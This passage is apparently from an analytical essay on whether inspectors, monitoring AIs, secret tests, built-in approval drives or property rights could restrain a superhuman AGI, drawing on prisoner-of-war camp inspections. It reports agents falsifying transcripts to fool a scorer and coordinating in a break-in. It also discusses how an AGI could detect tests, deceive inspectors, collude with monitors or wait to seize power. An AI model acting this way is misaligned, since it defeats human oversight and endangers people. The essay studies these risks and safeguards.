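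Such records are useful only if they are accurate. In the Hugging Face investigation, METR found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts. The agents' chains of thought suggested that they were trying to fool an automated scoring program, not human investigators. All the falsifications METR found were obvious, but it warned that more skilful tampering would have been harder to detect.

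## Whether any observer could restrain a superhuman AGI

Companies that admit evaluators today can still retrain or switch off the systems being tested. They might lose that control over a superhuman AGI, an artificial general intelligence that outperforms people at nearly every intellectual task, including persuasion and deception. No such system exists yet, so arguments about restraining one rely on theory, the behaviour of weaker systems and comparisons with people.

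### How far the analogy holds

In the comparison with the camps, the AGI is the captor and people are the prisoners. The AGI controls what people need to live, such as electricity, factories and communications, and its aims conflict with theirs. People hold nothing it would mind losing, so they cannot retaliate. The conflict need not involve malice. The law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026) that an AI is dangerous if its goals conflict with people's, it can plan strategically and it has moderate power.

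The comparison is imperfect, and most of the differences make things worse for people. A prisoner usually had a home state beyond the captor's reach, but if an AGI's power extended everywhere, no government would be beyond its reach. Polish prisoners after 1939 and German prisoners after May 1945 came closest to this situation. Most captors also expected the war to end, after which they would want their own men back and might face trial. An AGI that had taken permanent control would have no such expectations.

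People have one major advantage over the prisoners, who could not choose their commandant's character. People will build the AGI and may be able to shape its aims.

| What camp inspection needed | How the camps provided it | What changes with a superhuman AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Captors admitted delegates, often to get the same visits for their own men | People would have to secure access before the AGI could refuse it |
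| Resistance to deception | Delegates compared lists, private interviews and what they saw | The AGI could anticipate these checks and make its records agree |
| A channel the captor did not control | Delegates reported through neutral embassies and Geneva | Most messages cross computer networks, which the AGI might control |
| An audience able to impose a cost | The enemy, allies, neutral states and later courts could all act | Perhaps only other AIs could |
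| A captor to whom the cost mattered | Most governments wanted supplies, allies or their own men back | The AGI's aims and remaining needs would decide this |

In the earlier model of deterrence, R is zero for a superhuman AGI and A may be close to zero. If A is that low, exposure alone would achieve nothing, and restraining the AGI would require a new audience or a change in what it wants.

### Human inspectors

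Human inspectors would have some advantages that no camp delegate had. They could copy the AGI, run the copies through thousands of slightly different situations, stop one mid-task and examine its internal calculations. A delegate could question a commandant but could not find out how the man would have behaved in another camp with nobody watching. If inspectors started before the AGI became superhuman, they might find dangerous aims while it was still bad at hiding them.

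Later on, the AGI might fool its observers. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes considers what would happen if people asked an AGI for a plan to make more powerful AI safe. If its goal was to please the people judging the answer, it would produce a convincing plan, but not necessarily a sound one. Byrnes points out that specialists already disagree about such plans, so some of them must be convinced by plans that would fail.

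Inspectors would also need AI to help them read the evidence. METR already needed such help with the Hugging Face transcripts, and inspectors who could not follow a superhuman system's reasoning would depend on it even more.

Even an inspector who found the truth would need to tell someone able to act on it. If a government could still cut off the AGI's electricity, one accurate report might be enough to restrain it. If no one could, the inspector would be like the UN staff who have documented torture in Russian prisons for years without ending it.

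People also could not infer much from an AGI's willingness to admit inspectors, because an AGI that was confident of deceiving the inspectors would have no reason to keep them out.

### Other AIs as observers

An AI of similar ability might understand what the AGI was doing. It could read every message and line of code without tiring, and compare the AGI's explanations with its own calculations. If it also controlled computers, money or factories, it could refuse to trade with the AGI or help people resist it. This would restore an audience able to penalize misconduct, as the American army did in 1945 when it suspended transfers of German prisoners to France.

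The main difficulty is that the monitoring AIs might share the AGI's aims or decide to cooperate with it. Developers often train their systems in similar ways and on similar material, so the systems may share faults. Suppose that each of three monitors has a 1 in 10 chance of failing to report a dangerous plan. If they fail independently, all three will fail only 1 time in 1,000. But if half of each monitor's failures come from a flaw that all three share, all three will fail about 1 time in 20, and adding ten more monitors with the same flaw would hardly lower that rate.

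AIs can also coordinate even when their developers intend to prevent it, as the agents that broke into Hugging Face did. Those agents were working on an immediate task, not a long-term plan to escape human control, so they are only limited evidence about a superhuman AGI. But they show that a developer cannot assume its monitors are separate just because it designed them to be.

Monitors with different aims might still reach an agreement at people's expense. In both world wars, belligerents bargained hard for their own captured men and did much less for anyone else's. Two powerful AIs could similarly promise not to attack each other and leave people out of the agreement. A monitoring AI would therefore need its own reason to protect people. It might depend on them for something, or its developers might have given it that aim. To give it that aim, though, they would have to solve much the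 same problem for the monitor that they could not solve for the AGI.

### An observer the AGI cannot rule out

An AGI might also hold back because it suspects that someone is watching. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Are You Living in a Computer Simulation?* (2003) that if advanced civilisations run many simulations of minds like ours, most such minds are simulated. Since nobody could be sure of being outside a simulation, he argued, even the original civilisation might have a selfish reason to behave well, in case a simulator rewards or punishes its conduct. In *Superintelligence* (2014) he applied the idea to AI, suggesting that a machine might avoid whatever it expected a simulator to punish, even if no simulator existed.

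A more ordinary version requires only testing. If developers often place an AGI in realistic situations where it seems able to take over, it may never be certain that a real opportunity isn't another test.

How much doubt would be enough depends on what the AGI gets from behaving well. Suppose that cooperation is worth C to it, that a real takeover is worth V, and that an attempt during a test is worth nothing because the testers shut it down. If s is the chance it gives to being in a test, it cooperates when

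C > (1 − s)V

or when s is greater than 1 − C/V. Let V be 100. If cooperation is worth 90, a 10 per cent suspicion is enough to restrain the AGI. If cooperation is worth 1, it must be more than 99 per cent sure that it is in a test. Secret tests therefore work best on a system that already gets most of what it wants from people.

A superhuman AGI could also look for evidence of whether it is being tested. If it starts with s at 0.5 and then observes something that the real world would always produce but that testers could fake only once in a hundred attempts, its estimate falls to about 0.01. For example, it might demand the result of an enormous new calculation that testers lacked the computing power to run. Present models already sometimes write that they are probably in a test, and a more capable system would presumably be better at distinguishing tests from the real world.

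A civilisation able to simulate a whole world could presumably fake such evidence, so the AGI might never rule out a simulation. But it would not know whether the simulators would punish a takeover, reward one or have no interest in people at all. If these possibilities seem equally likely, they give the AGI no reason to choose one course over another. Bostrom's *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (2024) explores whether powerful beings elsewhere might share norms that an AGI ought to respect. Even if such norms exist, they may not protect people.

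Secret testing would also require people to deceive the AGI regularly. The AGI would then have good reason to doubt their promises, including any promise to reward it for cooperating.

Risk aversion might restrain the AGI in a similar way. Drawing on a proposal by William MacAskill and Elliott Thornley, a commenter on Byrnes's notes argues that a risk-averse AI would accept a small guaranteed payment instead of gambling on a takeover. Byrnes replies that it might then earn the payment by giving advice that pleased its employers but did not work. Risk aversion also gives an AGI little reason to hold back once success is nearly certain, and Byrnes warns that one that merely feared getting caught "will just wait until it has a really good plan".

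### An observer inside the AGI

People sometimes follow rules even when nobody is likely to find out. Byrnes (2025), in *Social drives 2*, attributes much of this to an innate drive he calls "Approval Reward". People feel pleasure when friends or people they admire think well of them, and displeasure when those people think badly of them. Imagining their reaction produces a weaker form of the same feeling. Byrnes would not be surprised if a typical person did this 10,000 times a day, often without noticing, and he thinks the habit develops into pride and a picture of oneself as an honest or helpful person. His account is speculative, since no experiment has yet found the groups of brain cells he thinks are responsible.

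Byrnes asks whether developers could build something similar into "brain-like AGI", a hypothetical system that would learn much as the human brain does, with reward and punishment signals shaping what it pursued. If the drive worked, it might restrain an AGI even if inspectors couldn't understand it and governments couldn't punish it.

The case for this rests on how people behave. Someone sitting on a sealed box containing a giant spider may stay anxious even though he knows the spider cannot get out. Byrnes thinks a person considering secretly breaking a rule can feel uneasy in the same way, at least in the short term. People also try to live up to the standards of Jesus or even a cartoon character. They cannot gain a cartoon character's approval by deceiving or threatening it, so the drive for approval does not have to lead to manipulation.

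In his 2026 notes, Byrnes sets out the opposing view as an argument with himself. When he is tempted to say something dishonest, he imagines being caught, because that could happen. A superhuman AGI could devise lies that nobody would ever detect, so it might have nothing to restrain it. If it craved admiration, it could also brainwash people into admiring it.

He answers that fear of exposure does not fully explain his own honesty. He dislikes lying even to people who would not mind, and he readily disagrees in public with people who will think less of him for it. Pride in being honest seems to matter more to him than the risk of getting caught. He concludes that such motives can survive an extreme imbalance of power, but only if they develop in the right way.

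Developers would have to find that way. If an AGI learned to take pride in whatever pleased a particular person, it might learn to seem honest, which Byrnes thinks is easier to learn than honesty. He prefers to start with something the AGI likes for its own sake. A strong dislike of confusion, for example, might grow into pride in finding the truth and sharing it. He believes something like this happened to him, but admits the mechanism looks convoluted and he does not fully understand it.

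In a comment on his essay *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, Byrnes says he has "strong concerns" that Approval Reward won't work on AGI, though he has no proof that it can't. Another commenter points out that people cannot edit their own minds and usually find it hard to fool everyone around them, but an AGI might be able to do both.

The camps suggest that it also matters whose approval a captor wants. An SS guard could want the approval of comrades and superiors who favored cruelty. In Byrnes's theory, the drive weakens when a person sees someone as unimportant and reverses when he sees them as an enemy. Byrnes thinks developers could more easily choose whom an AGI admires than parents can choose their teenagers' friends. But he also notes that powerful people tend to surround themselves with flatterers. An AGI might do the same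 if it could replace its audience.

Developers could test whether an AGI has its own motive to behave well by varying how likely it thinks exposure is. If it behaves worse as that risk falls, it is probably weighing the consequences. If it behaves equally well when exposure seems impossible, it may have such a motive. But an AGI without one would also behave well if it suspected a test, so the experiment could not easily distinguish lasting honesty from waiting for a safer chance to misbehave.

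### Giving the AGI something to lose

Salib and Goldstein want to give AIs a stake in peace instead of relying on the threat of retaliation. Under present law an AI is its owner's property. If its goals differ from the owner's, the owner has good reason to switch it off or retrain it, and the AI has good reason to resist. They model this as a prisoner's dilemma. Each side gets 3,000 if both leave each other alone and 1,000 if both attack. If only one attacks, the attacker gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. Each side therefore does better by attacking, whatever the other side does.

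A treaty against attacking would not help, because the winner would leave no court to enforce it. Salib and Goldstein propose many small contracts instead. For example, an AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time, and a court could enforce that exchange. AIs would therefore need the right to make contracts, own property and sue those who harm them. If each exchange is worth 3 to each side, 1,667 exchanges are worth 5,001 to each, slightly more than a successful attack. If AIs owned property, a court could also take it away when they broke the law.

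The scheme would still need observers. Salib and Goldstein would deny AIs broad rights to privacy, to improve themselves and to copy themselves without oversight, and someone would have to check that the AIs obeyed. Salib and Goldstein also accept that attacking remains rational for either side if it expects the other to attack, so each must be able to trust the other.

The result depends heavily on the AGI's patience. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, which gives less weight to later gains, and say that including it would generally just mean more exchanges are needed. But if each exchange counts for 0.999 times as much as the one before, even an endless series is worth only 3/(1 − 0.999), or 3,000, which is less than the 5,000 from an attack. The factor has to exceed 0.9994 for cooperation to be worth more. Their numbers are only illustrative, and exchanges that grew more valuable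 over time would make cooperation easier, but an AGI that gave too little weight to later gains might still attack.

A more serious objection is that people may have nothing to sell. Salib and Goldstein answer with comparative advantage, the principle that it can make sense to hire someone who is worse than you at a job if your time is worth more elsewhere. A lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her taxes in half an hour is better off paying a slower accountant $300. An AGI short of computer chips might likewise pay people to maintain its machines and save the chips for work it valued more. If it were short of energy, however, it would have no reason to spend any on keeping people alive, and Salib and Goldstein concede that it would have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply and let people starve.

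Comparative advantage shows only that trade can leave both sides better off than if they had no dealings. A commenter on *Comparative advantage and AI* points out that one side may do even better by killing the other and taking its property. Econlib's *AI and Comparative Advantage* adds that the principle does not determine how the two sides divide the gains. People might trade with an AGI and receive barely enough to live on.

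Salib and Goldstein also cite research linking trade with peace, including a study that found less violence today in Indian cities with a long history of trade between Hindus and Muslims. But neither community could easily destroy or replace the other, and a superhuman AGI might be able to do both to humans. *Beyond Control* considers the objection that we do not give thieves property rights just because they can steal. It answers, in part, that a government would bargain with thieves as powerful as itself. That is a reason for people to bargain with an AGI, but a much stronger AGI would not have the same reason to bargain with them.

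In a footnote, Salib and Goldstein suggest a "dead hand", a system that would automatically destroy resources the AI valued if the AI took over. This would bring back retaliation in its original sense. But an AGI capable of a takeover might disable the system first, and a false alarm could destroy resources people also needed.

### What people could offer

Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts is more hopeful about trade between unequal parties. Her essay *We don't trade with ants* (2023) responds to the common argument that an advanced AI would not trade with people, just as people don't trade with ants. She argues that ants could do plenty of useful work, such as cleaning the insides of pipes or finding leaks in walls. By her rough estimate, a million ants could clean the floor of a small cafeteria for about $5 worth of food a day. She says people don't hire ants because they can't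 tell them what work they want done or what they would give in return.

An AGI could talk to people, so even someone with no useful skills could agree to move out of its way. Getting that agreement might take the AGI less effort than killing him. Grace also argues that stealing is a poor substitute for trade when the weaker party's value lies in what it can do. Killing ants, for example, would give people little except dirt and a few crumbs.

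But people's inability to communicate with ants also prevents them from forcing ants to work. An AGI could give people orders and threaten anyone who refused. Captors forced prisoners to work this way in both world wars, and France kept doing it to German prisoners after the second. Even if an AGI kept people alive because they were useful, they might not be free or safe.

People may not remain useful to AI either. Grace accepts that AI will probably learn to do everything people can, though not necessarily as soon as it becomes powerful. People would then be less useful to it than ants could be to us if we could talk to them. Grace (2026), in *AI*, describes AI as the industrialisation of mental work, which until recently came almost entirely from human brains and was slow and expensive to expand. If mental work becomes abundant, people will have less to offer in exchange for their safety.

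### Before and after people lose control

These proposals are more likely to work while people can still switch AI off, withhold chips from it and keep it away from essential services. During that period an AGI has something to lose, and human inspectors can report to people who can act. Once people lose these powers, any institution that depends on human enforcement loses most of its effect.

| What people would have to build first | What it could do while they hold power | What it could do afterwards |
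|---|---|---|
| A register of AI chips, data centres and running copies | Help inspectors find hidden systems | Very little, unless a friendly AI can act on it |
| Inspectors with a legal right of entry, and an authority that can order a halt | Stop a system before it controls essential services | Very little, because nobody can enforce the order |
| Monitoring AIs with separate training and their own resources | Check far more evidence than people can | Impose a cost, if they still act for people |
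| Courts that enforce contracts with AIs | Let both sides build a record of kept promises | Support trade for as long as the AGI gains from it |
| Tested ways to give an AI lasting, considerate motives | Let developers compare methods and discard the failures | Restrain the AGI without outside enforcement |

The register would serve the same purpose for AI systems as capture cards did for prisoners. An inspector who knows how many copies of a model should be running, and where, can ask about a missing copy or find one that should not exist. Inspectors would also need a way to report that does not depend on a network the AGI might control, such as meeting officials in person.

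People would have to build monitoring AIs early, because an AGI that was already dominant could stop them. Developers would need to train the monitors separately and test whether they collude. Legislatures would also have to act in advance for contracts to build trust. Salib and Goldstein warn that legal change is slow and that a suitable system is unlikely to appear on its own when people need it.

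Research on motives matters most for the later period, since an AGI that cares about people might go on treating them well when nobody can force it to. It is also the hardest item in the table to verify, because an AGI with hostile aims would have good reason to behave well until it could win. Similarly, an inspector who had visited only the Allied camps of early 1945 would not have predicted how the same armies treated Germans after the surrender.

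People may not notice when they pass from one period to the other, because an AGI could hide how strong it had become. The authority that could order a halt would therefore have to act on incomplete evidence. It could refuse to let any AGI run power grids, weapons or chip factories until independent inspectors had tested the AGI's motives and the monitoring AIs were working. Developers and governments would lose money and time by waiting, and their rivals might not wait. But as long as people controlled the grids, weapons and factories, they could withhold them from an AGI that an inspector had caught lying.
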